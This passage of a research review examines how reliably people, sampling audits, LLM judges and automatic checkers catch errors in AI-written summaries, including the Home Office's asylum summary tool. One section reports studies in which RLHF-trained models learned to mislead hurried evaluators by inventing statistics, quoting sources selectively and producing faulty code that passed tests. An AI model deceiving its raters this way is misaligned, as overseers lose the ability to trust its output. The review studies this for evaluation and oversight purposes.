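The researchers manually reviewed up to 25 summaries per benchmark that were labeled "faithful" but contained a sentence all five judges had flagged, comparing the flagged sentences with the source. In one confirmed error, the summary described Barcelona as six points clear, but in the article the manager was six games away from winning the title. Other confirmed errors were trivial, such as leftover website text inviting readers to click for more news. Because the researchers reviewed only flagged sentences, the 50% to 89% figures are not error rates for approved summaries in general.

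The correlations are weaker evidence of averaging than they seem. HaluEval has the widest gap, but its "faithful" labels are not human verdicts. HaluEval assumed that the reference summaries published with news articles were faithful. Some labels in AggreFact-CNN come from annotators who marked individual errors. A later conversion counted any error as making the summary unfaithful, so nobody had a chance to average. The judges' own mistakes also matter, because one false alarm turns a summary's minimum to 0 but lowers its mean only a little. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many mistakes their test could tolerate. Their estimates of the judges' mistakes were all within that limit, but on the two AggreFact benchmarks the margins of error mostly extended past it.

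The manual review is firmer evidence that summaries labeled "faithful" can contain real errors. It can't show whether people missed those errors or noticed and forgave them. Most of the summaries are only a few sentences long, and the evidence from DiverSumm, the one benchmark with longer summaries, is mixed. People probably overlook more in a summary with 25 claims, but this study didn't test that.

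Reviewers can miss errors even when they judge one sentence at a time. Zhang and colleagues also examined 20 sentences that people had individually labelled as faithful but in which all five judges had flagged some part, and confirmed an error in nine. One sentence referred to Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. Another stated that a city would provide land for housing, when officials had only recommended approving the terms. It is safer to split such sentences into separate facts, judge each one, and then apply the minimum rule.

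To shorten a thorough check, Krishna and colleagues tested whether annotators could judge only a random half of a summary's clauses. This ranked summaries in nearly the same order as full annotation did. The order was the same for about nine in ten pairs (Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89), but the standard deviation between annotators rose by 30% to 40%. Checking half the clauses may therefore be enough to compare summarising systems that make many mistakes, as the systems in that study did. It is much less useful for approving one good summary. If one claim in a 30-claim summary is wrong, a reviewer who checks a random half of the claims has a 50% chance of missing it.

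### Claims on which careful people disagree

Sometimes a reviewer finds the right passage and still can't decide whether it supports the summary. Ding and colleagues define two kinds of sentence that cause this. One is the *out-dependent* sentence, which follows from the source only when combined with outside knowledge. For example, a news article mentioned that Jack Nicklaus had collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary said he had won the Masters golf tournament six times. A golf fan would approve this immediately, but a careful reviewer who doesn't know that the winner receives a green jacket would find no support for it.

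An *ambiguous* sentence has two plausible readings that deserve different verdicts. For example, one summary included the claim that a factory had moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The protests did happen in 2007, but the article gave no date for the move. The sentence is accurate if the year refers to the protests, but partly fabricated if it refers to the move.

Of 2,044 sentences from AI summaries of short texts, Ding and colleagues classed 15% as unfaithful, 9% as out-dependent (requiring outside knowledge to verify) and fewer than 1% as ambiguous. For GPT-5, 6% were unfaithful, but another 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. Its error rate could be 6% or 22%, depending on how strictly a reviewer treats the unclear cases. Reviewers should therefore agree beforehand on what readers can be expected to know, especially when comparing error rates between models or over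 time.

### What doctors correct

Doctors who review AI drafts about their own patients have a great advantage over the council officer because they saw much of what the draft describes. Even so, they miss some kinds of error much more often than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge documents that staff assembled from standard templates or that doctors edited from an AI draft. The analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

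Doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. A model might, for instance, expand "MS" to "multiple sclerosis" when the doctor meant "mitral stenosis". The numbers are small, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. A likely reason is that an invented finding surprises a doctor who has just examined the child, while a wrong expansion replaces an abbreviation that is in the notes, so it looks like routine rewording.

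The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a hospital that counted edits would have concluded they were reviewing carefully. Yesil recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the final documents to find which errors survive. The surviving errors don't appear to have been dangerous, since assessors rated no discrepancy in the 117 final records written for physicians as seriously consequential.

Experience may matter as well. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote discharge notes from the same 50 AI drafts. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians deleted the error, and the least experienced one left it in. This is weak evidence because it involves only one error.

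The researchers also found omissions in six drafts and checked the notes the same physicians had written by hand for those cases. In 21 of the 36 notes, the physician had left out the same item as the AI. Either the items were unimportant or the physicians had missed the same important details as the model, and the researchers favour the first explanation. *For the record*, a review article, expresses more concern about omissions, but it also cites evidence that human review can be very effective overall, cutting clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

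### Training on hurried judgements

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates errors where reviewers miss them. This argument has some experimental support, although later work has weakened it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training on people's judgements through a reward model.

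In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, enough time to read about a fifth of the passage at 240 words a minute. They earned twice as much for a correct decision. The correct answers came from people who had worked without a time limit. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

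The researchers compared judgements of the model's output before and after RLHF. For questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers.

| Task | Wrong judgements, before | Wrong judgements, after | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
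| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became hardly any better at the tasks, but people approved their output more often. With the specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent the full three minutes on output from both before and after the models' training, so they hadn't become lazier.

The trained model made its wrong answers more convincing by inventing statistics, arguing more consistently and selectively quoting real fragments of the passage. A selective quotation would pass a quick check of a source link. On the programming task, faulty programs often passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, and they were harder to read than before training. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs may be misled in the same way into concluding that the model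 has improved.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems with the question task (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. The model in training was given a passage cut so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, it lacked the information needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The model therefore could not learn to be correct and could earn a higher reward only by being more persuasive.

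Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could fit it, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models for the other two rows of the table. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but doubt that these experiments show how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

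The human results still show that people in a hurry can do worse than chance against a persuasive model. They are weaker evidence that training on hurried judgements produces such a model, partly because the reward models were not trained on the three-minute judgements. The specific reward model was trained on judgements made without a time limit.

One of the two flaws, a reward model that never saw the passage, resembles a real problem with rating summaries. A summariser normally receives the source, so it can learn to be accurate. But a person who rates summaries of a book they haven't read can reward only what sounds right, much like that reward model. Developers who rely on such ratings also need to have people slowly check a separate set of summaries against the source, before and after training. If approval rises but accuracy on that set doesn't, the model has probably learned to please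 its raters.

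## How much does checking a random sample prove?

If developers draw that separate set of summaries at random, checking it is a sampling audit, and the arithmetic is the same as for a council that monitors hundreds of summaries a month.

### From clean checks to an upper limit

Suppose a share *p* of all claims is wrong, and a reviewer checks *n* claims drawn at random. Each claim has a chance of 1 − *p* of being right, so the chance that all *n* are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

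1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of claims are wrong, 20 checks have a 33% chance of turning up an error, and 50 checks have a 64% chance.

More often, a reviewer has found no errors and wants to know how high the error rate could still be. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening, which means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

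p ≈ 3/n

If a reviewer checks a random sample of 100 items and finds no errors, they can rule out error rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this estimate, 3 divided by the number of items checked, the rule of three. The table gives exact numbers.

| To rule out an error rate above | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

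Allowing for one error requires a larger sample. To still rule out an error rate above 1%, the reviewer has to plan for 473 checks.

The size of the whole collection hardly matters, as long as the sample is a small part of it. Finding no errors in 299 randomly chosen claims proves roughly as much about a collection of a million claims as it does about a collection of 10,000.

The reviewer's ability to recognise errors matters much more. If reviewers catch only a share *c* of the errors they see, the upper limit on the error rate after *n* clean checks rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*cn*). The doctors in the children's emergency department corrected 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations, or 27%. At that catch rate, 299 clean checks would rule out only error rates above 3.7%. If reviewers never notice some kind of error, no number of checks can put an upper limit on its rate.

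### Claims from the same summary

The formulas also assume that errors are independent, but errors within one summary tend to cluster. A reviewer who checks all 30 claims in each of ten summaries has made 300 checks but has seen the model handle only ten sources.

Statisticians adjust for this with the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of claims checked per summary, and ρ measures how far claims in the same summary share a verdict, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always). With 30 claims per summary and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 6.8. The 300 checks are worth about 44 independent ones, and finding no errors in them rules out error rates above roughly 7%, rather than 1%.

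A sample with no errors gives no information about how errors cluster, so a cautious reviewer would count ten error-free summaries as ten checks. These rule out only that more than 26% of summaries contain an error.

The remedy is to pool the claims from all the month's summaries and sample from the pool, so that few of the sampled claims come from the same summary. This takes longer because almost every claim comes from a source the reviewer hasn't seen. At the median times that Krishna and colleagues measured for short stories, checking 299 claims would take nearly ten hours if every source were new, compared with about three and a half hours if the reviewer checked each story's claims together.

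### Serious errors and trivial ones

In an overall error rate, a wrong date counts as much as a wrong weight limit. Suppose a council's summaries contain 10,000 claims in a month, and 500 of them state safety restrictions. A random sample of 400 claims would include only about 20 safety claims. Even if all 20 were correct, the error rate among safety claims could be as high as 14%.

The council can instead *stratify*, which means dividing the claims into groups before drawing a sample from each. It might check 200 safety claims and 200 others. Say reviewers find four errors among the safety claims (2%) and ten among the rest (5%). To get the overall rate, the council weights each group by its share of all claims:

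0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 5% = 4.85%

Dividing 14 errors by 400 checks gives 3.5%, which underestimates the month's error rate because safety claims make up a far larger share of the sample than of the month's output.

The council can also set a different standard for each group, such as requiring 299 clean checks for safety claims and only 59 for background detail. It has to group the claims by something visible before the check, such as their subject. The harm an error would do becomes clear only once someone finds it, so reviewers should also record each error's severity and report a separate error rate for each level. Reviewers can't find omissions by sampling the summary's claims, so they also need a random sample of the source.

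### Why a low average does not clear one summary

Suppose an audit correctly finds that 2% of a council's summaries are faulty. That average could combine a 1% fault rate for short, routine reports, which make up 95% of the total, with a 21% rate for long engineering reports, which make up the other 5%. The bridge report is in the second group, so its summary would have a 79% chance of being sound, not the 98% that the officer might infer from the average.

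Auditing long reports separately would reveal the higher rate, but the officer would still know only how often summaries of that type go wrong. The officer would have to assign the same 21% chance of error to every summary in that group, sound or faulty, until somebody checked it against its sources.

### Correcting an LLM judge with a human sample

An LLM judge can score every summary, but it makes mistakes. People can score a small sample of the same summaries to measure those mistakes and correct the judge's total.

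Say a council has 2,000 summaries and the judge flags 200 of them, or 10%, as faulty. People then review 200 summaries drawn at random from the 2,000, with these results:

| | People found a fault | People found no fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged it | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Judge passed it | 10 | 166 | 176 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

In this sample, people found faults in 15% of summaries and the judge flagged 12%, so the judge's rate was three percentage points too low. Adding that difference to its rate for the whole collection gives the corrected estimate:

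10% + (15% − 12%) = 13%

The human reviews alone would have given 15%. The corrected figure is lower because the sample happened to contain a larger share of flagged summaries than the whole collection. Its margin of error is also smaller, at about 3.5 percentage points instead of 4.7. Without the judge, the council would need about 340 human reviews to get a margin that small.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends this kind of estimate over the common practice of showing that a judge agrees with people on a few examples and then relying on the judge alone. The correction is valid even if the judge is inaccurate, because people choose at random what to review. A poor judge only makes the estimate less precise.

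Kim also derives how many human reviews are necessary. Let *n\** be the number that would give the desired precision without a judge, *N* the number of items the judge scores, and *R²* the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings can predict. Solved for the number of human reviews, *n*, the formula is

n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²)]

If people would need to review 200 items without a judge, they need to review only 65 when a judge scores 2,000 items with an R² of 0.7. However many more items the judge scores, people would still need to review at least 200 × (1 − R²) = 60.

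An R² of 0.7 is hard to achieve. The judge in the council example, which caught two-thirds of the faulty summaries and raised few false alarms, has an R² of 0.5, so people would need to review 105 of the 2,000. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the largest judge's scores correlated with the benchmark labels at 0.47 at most, for an R² of about 0.22. At that level, the number of summaries people need to review drops only from 200 to 160. The labels contained mistakes, so the judge may have been better than this correlation suggests.

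Kim suggests that people review more of the items on which the judge is less reliable. In one example, there are 500 items of each of two kinds, and the judge's R² is 0.8 on the first kind and 0.3 on the second. The design that needs the fewest reviews has people check 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. But this usually reduces the number of reviews only slightly compared with reviewing the same share of both kinds. The reduction reaches 12.9% when the judge is excellent on one kind and nearly useless on the other, and is barely 2% when the R² values are 0.6 and 0.3.

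The calculation depends on an estimate of R² from a pilot study, and if that estimate is too high, people will review too few items. The calculation also assumes that human ratings are correct, so errors that people overlook remain in the corrected estimate, however many items the judge scores.

### Judges that look accurate but save no work

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, are less optimistic about judges. They use human verdicts to estimate how often a judge accepts right answers (*s*) and wrong ones (*α*). If the judge accepts a share *q* of everything, the true share of right answers is

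θ = (q − α) / (s − α)

For the council's 2,000 summaries, *q* is 0.90, *s* is 166/170 and *α* is 10/30. The formula gives 88% sound summaries and 12% faulty ones, close to the 13% from the other method.

The precision of this estimate depends on the gap between *s* and *α*, and a judge can have high overall accuracy even when that gap is small. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84% of the time. But GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored nearly as well. The researchers calculated that using Claude Sonnet 5 to judge GPT-5.5 would take four times as many human verdicts as checking a random sample of answers without an AI judge. Only 6 of the 56 pairings reduced the human work on a set of text questions, and none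 did on questions with images.

This seems to contradict Kim's finding that even a mediocre judge saves some reviews. The results probably differ because Choi and colleagues' method uses human verdicts only to measure the judge's mistakes, whereas Kim's also uses them as direct evidence about the items people reviewed. A council that already has verdicts on a random sample should use them in both ways. Neither paper tested its method on summaries of long documents.

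Choi and colleagues also tested whether a model's stated confidence can guide an audit. They sorted answers into bands by confidence, checked a random sample from each band and weighted each band's results by the band's size. Confidence did not predict accuracy well, and on questions with images one model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by as much as 60 percentage points. The method still works, because it uses confidence only to group the answers.

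Sampling each band in proportion to its size made the estimate slightly more accurate than plain random sampling would. With 200 checks of GPT-5.5's answers, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points, where plain random sampling would give about 2.8. Checking the same number of answers in every band raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers were in one or two bands and too few of the checks went there.

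### Auditing continuously

A council that monitors its summaries every week will be tempted to stop checking as soon as the result looks good, which undermines the usual guarantee. Suppose a reviewer plans 299 checks, finds exactly one error and decides to continue to 473. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of the system passing at either 299 or 473 checks is 7.6%, not 5%.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep the guarantee no matter when checking stops. LLM judges score each item as it arrives, and a random draw decides whether a person also reviews it. The chance of review varies between items but is never zero. To compensate, the method counts a human verdict ten times if the item had a 10% chance of review, and twice if it had a 50% chance. It produces an interval and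 updates it as results come in. The interval is designed to have at least a 95% chance, or whatever level the user sets, of containing the true rate throughout.

On a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the interval to ten percentage points, while the best existing alternative needed about 1,100. A random sample with its size fixed in advance would need at most 385 labels, and no judge, for an ordinary 95% interval of that width. Being able to stop at any time therefore requires many more labels, so an auditor who can commit to a sample size should do so.

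The method also assumes that the mix of items and the quality of the output stay the same. After a software update, the running estimate would combine summaries from the old system with those from the new one, so the council would have to start a new count.

### The riskiest summary is not always the one to review

A review is useful only if its result could change what happens to the summary. The summaries most likely to be faulty are therefore not necessarily the best ones to give reviewers, since a summary that is almost certainly faulty can go straight back for rewriting.

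Suppose acting on a faulty summary of an engineering report costs the council £5,000 on average, and having an engineer read the report and write a new summary costs £500. Suppose also that a check always reveals whether a summary is faulty. Without a check, the council either accepts the summary or has it rewritten, whichever it expects to cost less. With a check, it pays for a rewrite only if the summary is faulty.

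| Chance of a fault | Cheaper choice without a check | Expected cost without a check | Expected cost with a check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Accept | £50 | £5 | £45 |
| 10% | Either | £500 | £50 | £450 |
| 50% | Rewrite | £500 | £250 | £250 |
| 90% | Rewrite | £500 | £450 | £50 |

A check is worth most when a summary has a 10% chance of a fault, the point at which the council is undecided. It is worth hardly more at 90% than at 1%. The 10% figure depends on how much the council would lose by acting on a faulty summary. If that loss were £50,000, checks would be worth most at only a 1% chance of a fault.

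A similar result holds when the aim is to estimate an error rate. Gao and colleagues set each item's chance of review in proportion to how uncertain the human verdict is, given everything known beforehand. For a yes-or-no verdict, where *p* is the chance of a fault, that uncertainty is √(p(1 − p)). It is highest when *p* is 50%, and it is the same at 10% and 90%.

All of this depends on knowing roughly which summaries are risky. An LLM judge may be confidently wrong about a whole class of them, and reviewers who see only the doubtful cases would never find out. Choi and colleagues warn that focusing on low-confidence outputs can underrepresent errors among the confident ones. The council should therefore reserve some of its reviews for a random sample of the summaries that look safe.

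### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses AI to summarise interviews with asylum seekers. The interview transcripts can exceed 50 pages, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The civil servants who decide asylum claims use the summaries to get to know a case.

In the 2024 pilot, specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker could use it, and removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. Because they checked them all, the 9% has no sampling error for the pilot itself. It may not hold for the rest of the country, because the two units that took part were not chosen to be representative. The check also protected claimants by keeping the rejected summaries from decision-makers.

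Checking every case this way would defeat the purpose of the tool. Decision-makers with summaries reviewed each transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster, which implies that a review without a summary took about 72 minutes. If a specialist needed that long to check each summary, checking would take about three times as much time as the tool saves.

The tool became operational across the asylum system in late April 2026, and specialists then checked only some of its summaries. The figures come from parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests that the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group compiled in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026). As Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, specialists checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. That leaves 19 without a reported result. Summaries that fail or that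 specialists flag go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. The failure rate depends on which of these numbers one uses:

| Basis | Failure rate | 95% interval, if the sample was random |
|---|---|---|
| 45 first-review failures among all 203 | 22% | 17% to 28% |
| 45 first-review failures among the 184 with a reported result | 24% | 19% to 31% |
| 30 second-review failures among all 203 | 15% | 11% to 20% |

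The last row is the best estimate only if the second review overrules the first and had covered every summary that needed it.

None of the published accounts explains how the specialists chose the 203 summaries they checked. Open Rights Group calls the process "dip sampling", which means picking some cases to inspect, not necessarily at random. If specialists favoured summaries that somebody had complained about, the true failure rate would be lower than 22%, and if they favoured simple cases it would probably be higher. Choi and colleagues give a formula for what checks establish when nothing is known about the unchecked items. Applied to 45 failures in 203 checks out of 70,000 summaries, it puts the overall failure rate between 0.06% and 99.8%. The intervals in the table are therefore valid only if the sample was random, which only the Home Office can confirm.

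The definition of a failure is clearer. In a reply that Illingworth quotes, the Home Office wrote that a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or if it scores 2 or below for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview. The marking form also has a score for relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't fail a summary by itself. A specialist could still fail a summary with a serious omission by judging it not useful, but doesn't have to.

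For this reason the 22% is not directly comparable with the pilot's 9%. The pilot counted missing information as a reason for removal, the later checks added usefulness as a criterion, and the cases may also have differed. Open Rights Group presents the increase as evidence that the tool does worse in real use, which may be true, but these differences could also explain it.

Open Rights Group also says that specialists checked just 0.3% of the summaries generated from April to July. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026) shows that these are the same 203 checks. The percentage comes from dividing 203 by an estimated 70,000 cases, based on an average of 17,515 a month. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Since the tool went live only in late April, three months of cases, or about 53,000,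 may be a better estimate, and the share would then be nearly 0.4%.

The small percentage of summaries checked is not a good reason to doubt the estimate, because a random sample of 203 is about as informative about 70,000 summaries as about 7,000. It is a much better reason to doubt that claimants are well protected. If about 22% of the 70,000 summaries were faulty, the specialists would have caught 45 of about 15,500 faulty summaries.

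Ministers have mostly replied that people, not the tool, decide claims. Alex Norris, the responsible minister until July, cited the pilot's 9% figure when an MP asked about error rates shortly before the rollout (Norris, *Asylum*, 2026). In an answer of 28 April, Norris wrote that decision-makers must read all the evidence in a case, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document. A day after the tool went live, arrangements for evaluating the summaries and collecting feedback were still "being set out". In another answer, also titled *Asylum*, the Home Office promised further evaluations "in due course". In June, Norris repeated that AI does not make asylum decisions.

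In the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the Information Commissioner, who rules on disputed requests for official information, decided that the Home Office could withhold material about its evaluation of pilot tests of asylum AI tools. Open Rights Group says the Home Office also refused to explain how it tests the tools for quality. Specialists did check 203 of the summaries, so the group's claim that they have "no quality assurance" goes too far. However, the regular quality checks that Norris described cover interviews and decisions, not the summaries.

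Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that nobody requires caseworkers to check the AI's output against the original. This is compatible with Norris's answer, because a person can read a whole transcript without comparing it with the summary. Caseworkers who notice a bad summary can report it to a dedicated inbox. Illingworth says the inbox received seven reports in four months. Either faulty summaries are much rarer than the specialists' sample suggests, or caseworkers seldom notice or report them.

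The department's defence would be strong if decision-makers read each transcript as carefully as they would without a summary. The pilot offers some evidence that they do, since a sample of decisions was of similar quality with and without the tool, and no interviewee thought a summary had influenced a decision. But the pilot was small, and specialists had already removed the worst summaries, so it did not test what happens when a decision-maker receives one. Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes the tool saves come from reviewing the transcript. The pilot summaries also contained no references to the transcript passages a reader could check them against. Without such links, participants in Kambhamettu and colleagues' study mostly failed to notice a summary's errors.

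## How reliable are automatic faithfulness checks on long sources?

An automatic checker can compare every claim in every summary with the source, which no council or ministry could afford to pay people to do. But the checker is useful only if it finds the relevant part of a long source and interprets it correctly. On sources of about 100,000 tokens, the length of a novel, the commercial models researchers tested in 2026 misjudged between a sixth and a third of the summaries.

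### How the checkers work

An *entailment model* is a small language model used to check whether one text follows from another. Given the passage "Repairs will cost £2 million" and the claim "Repairs will cost £3 million", it should classify the claim as contradicted. If the passage doesn't mention repairs, it should classify the claim as unsupported. Most of these models can process only a short text at a time.

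Question-answering checkers, such as *LongSumEval*, compare answers drawn from the summary with answers drawn from the source, so they can find only the errors that their questions cover.

Claim-by-claim verification adds a step before the comparison. In the pipeline that *RH-RAG* (2026) describes, one model discards sentences that state no facts, splits the rest into single claims and replaces pronouns with names. The program then retrieves the passages most similar to each claim, and an entailment model labels the claim as supported, unsupported or contradicted. The score is the share of claims with support. (*RH-RAG* calls this share "coverage", but it measures faithfulness and would not change if the text omitted half the source.)

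An LLM judge can do the whole check from one set of instructions. In *HalluScan* (2026), for instance, a judge splits an answer into claims and compares each with the supplied text and with general knowledge. Using general knowledge is risky for summaries, because the judge may approve a statement that is true but isn't in the source.

### What a judge needs to see

Some judges receive only the text they have to judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) describe a user who asked a system what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system answered that its sources didn't say, although one of them gave a price per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts, but caught the error when it was also given the sources.

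The researchers measured this effect with *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty items that a judge flags and the share of sound items that it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but it did worse without the source than the cheapest did with it. A correct reference summary did not make up for a missing source, since a judge that received only the reference scored 0.552 on news summaries.

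When given only the 11% of the source most relevant to the claims, the judges found 98% as many errors as they did with all of it. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors they found by two to five percentage points. These results are encouraging for checking long sources, but the tests used public benchmarks with much shorter sources, where the relevant passage is easier to find.

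Kumar and colleagues also tested a cheaper program built on an entailment model. It matched an LLM judge on text that stayed close to its source, finding 92.7% of errors compared with the judge's 91.5%, and it raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But it scored 0.522 on summaries that paraphrased the source, which is hardly better than guessing.

### Matching summary sentences to passages

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, set out a common way to use a short-text checker on a long source:

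1. Convert every sentence of the summary and the source into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings.
2. For each summary sentence, find the *K* source sentences with the most similar embeddings.
3. Widen each of these into a window by adding the *w* sentences before it and the *w* sentences after it.
4. Have the checker score the summary sentence against each window, and keep the highest score.
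5. Average the scores of all the summary's sentences.

If *M* is the checker, *sⱼ* a summary sentence and *dⱼ,ₖ* the *k*-th window for that sentence, step 4 is

score(sⱼ) = max over k of M(sⱼ, dⱼ,ₖ)

The table applies the method to four sentences about the bridge report, with *K* = 2 and invented scores between 0 and 1.

| Summary sentence | Correct? | Best window | Other window | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
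| "The bridge is safe for cars." | Yes | Page 211 permits light vehicles: 0.95 | Page 14 describes the car park: 0.10 | 0.95 |
| "The bridge has closed three times since 2015." | Yes | Page 30 records one closure: 0.30 | Page 95 records another: 0.25 | 0.30 |
| "Nobody has ever replaced the bearings." | Yes | Page 212 tells contractors to replace them: 0.15 | Page 60 describes their corrosion: 0.10 | 0.15 |
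| "Contractors will finish the repairs in June." | No | Page 12 gives June as the date: 0.95 | Page 290 moves it to September: 0.05 | 0.95 |

The average is 0.59. A reviewer who checked only the sentences scoring below 0.5 would see two correct ones and miss the false one.

The claim about closures fails because its evidence is spread over three pages. Retrieving more windows would not help, since the checker scores each one separately and none records all three closures. The claim about the bearings fails because no single passage can show that they were never replaced. Someone would have to check the whole maintenance history to confirm that. The false claim about June passes because step 4 keeps only the best score, so the page that contradicts the claim doesn't affect the result. Averaging adds to the problem, since one false sentence barely lowers the score of a long summary.

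NoCha is a benchmark of 1,001 pairs of claims about recent novels, with one true claim and one false claim in each pair. One true claim about *The Tainted Cup* is that a character cannot work out what type of portal a certain key opens. The character fails because the object is actually a cure for poisoning. A search for passages about the key and the portal could easily miss this and return only passages in which characters still think the object is a key.

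*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, 2024) tested models on pairs of claims about books. The best model at the time judged both claims correctly in 55.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Models did much better on pairs that a single sentence could settle than on pairs that required reasoning about the whole book. Their explanations were often wrong even when their verdicts were right, so a plausible explanation is not a good reason for a reviewer to accept a verdict.

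### A test with harmless edits

A good checker should give the same score to two summaries that mean the same thing. Mujahid and colleagues used this principle to test six checkers without having people read the sources. They had GPT-4o edit summaries in seven ways that should not affect faithfulness: paraphrasing, simplifying sentences, substituting synonyms, using less varied vocabulary, compressing the text, adding an unrelated sentence from the source, and rewriting statements as equivalent negatives, such as "not unsafe" for "safe". The summaries covered science fiction stories, European Court of Human Rights judgments and sets of computer science papers.

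Every checker's scores changed in response to some of the edits. The table also gives average scores for the unedited legal summaries, first with single source sentences as evidence (*w* = 0) and then with two more sentences on each side (*w* = 2).

| Checker | How it works | Main weakness in the test | Legal summaries, w = 0 | Legal summaries, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | Estimates how likely a language model is to write the summary, given the source | Lower scores after nearly every edit to legal summaries | 0.15 | 0.16 |
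| SummaC-ZS | Entailment model | Compressed and negated summaries | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| SummaC-Conv | Entailment model with a learned way of combining scores | Compressed and negated summaries | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| AlignScore | Model trained on entailment, question answering and summarisation | Large drops for paraphrased, compressed and negated legal summaries | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| UniEval | Treats evaluation as question answering | Negated summaries in all three collections | 0.81 | 0.84 |
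| MiniCheck | Small model trained to check facts | Small changes overall, largest for negated legal summaries | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The same summaries score 0.16 on one checker and 0.84 on another, so a score of 0.6 can't be interpreted without knowing which checker produced it. Widening the windows alone nearly doubles AlignScore's result. Mujahid and colleagues describe higher scores with wider windows as an improvement, which is reasonable if the summaries are mostly faithful, but scores would also rise if wider windows made the checker more lenient.

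The checkers gave broad claims lower scores than specific ones on legal judgments and stories. The researchers measured a claim's breadth by its average similarity to all the sentences in the source. A broad claim resembles many passages a little, and no single passage fully supports it. On the computer science papers, many checkers scored broad claims higher, possibly because several papers stated the same general point.

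The test shows that the checkers are inconsistent, but not how often they are wrong, because nobody labelled the summaries as faithful or unfaithful. Some edits may also have changed the meaning. One edit used a sentence copied from the source, which has perfect support, so it should change the average.

### LongNovel: accuracy from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens

*LongNovel* (2026) does measure accuracy. Its test set has 600 summaries of long passages from Chinese and English novels, and half of them contain false content. Some of the false summaries contain models' own mistakes, which other models identified. The rest are summaries written by people, into which models inserted errors. Two researchers checked 204 summaries and agreed closely on which were false. The table gives balanced accuracy by source length, with 95% confidence intervals where the researchers calculated them.

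| Checker | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 (0.590–0.770) | 0.670 (0.580–0.760) |
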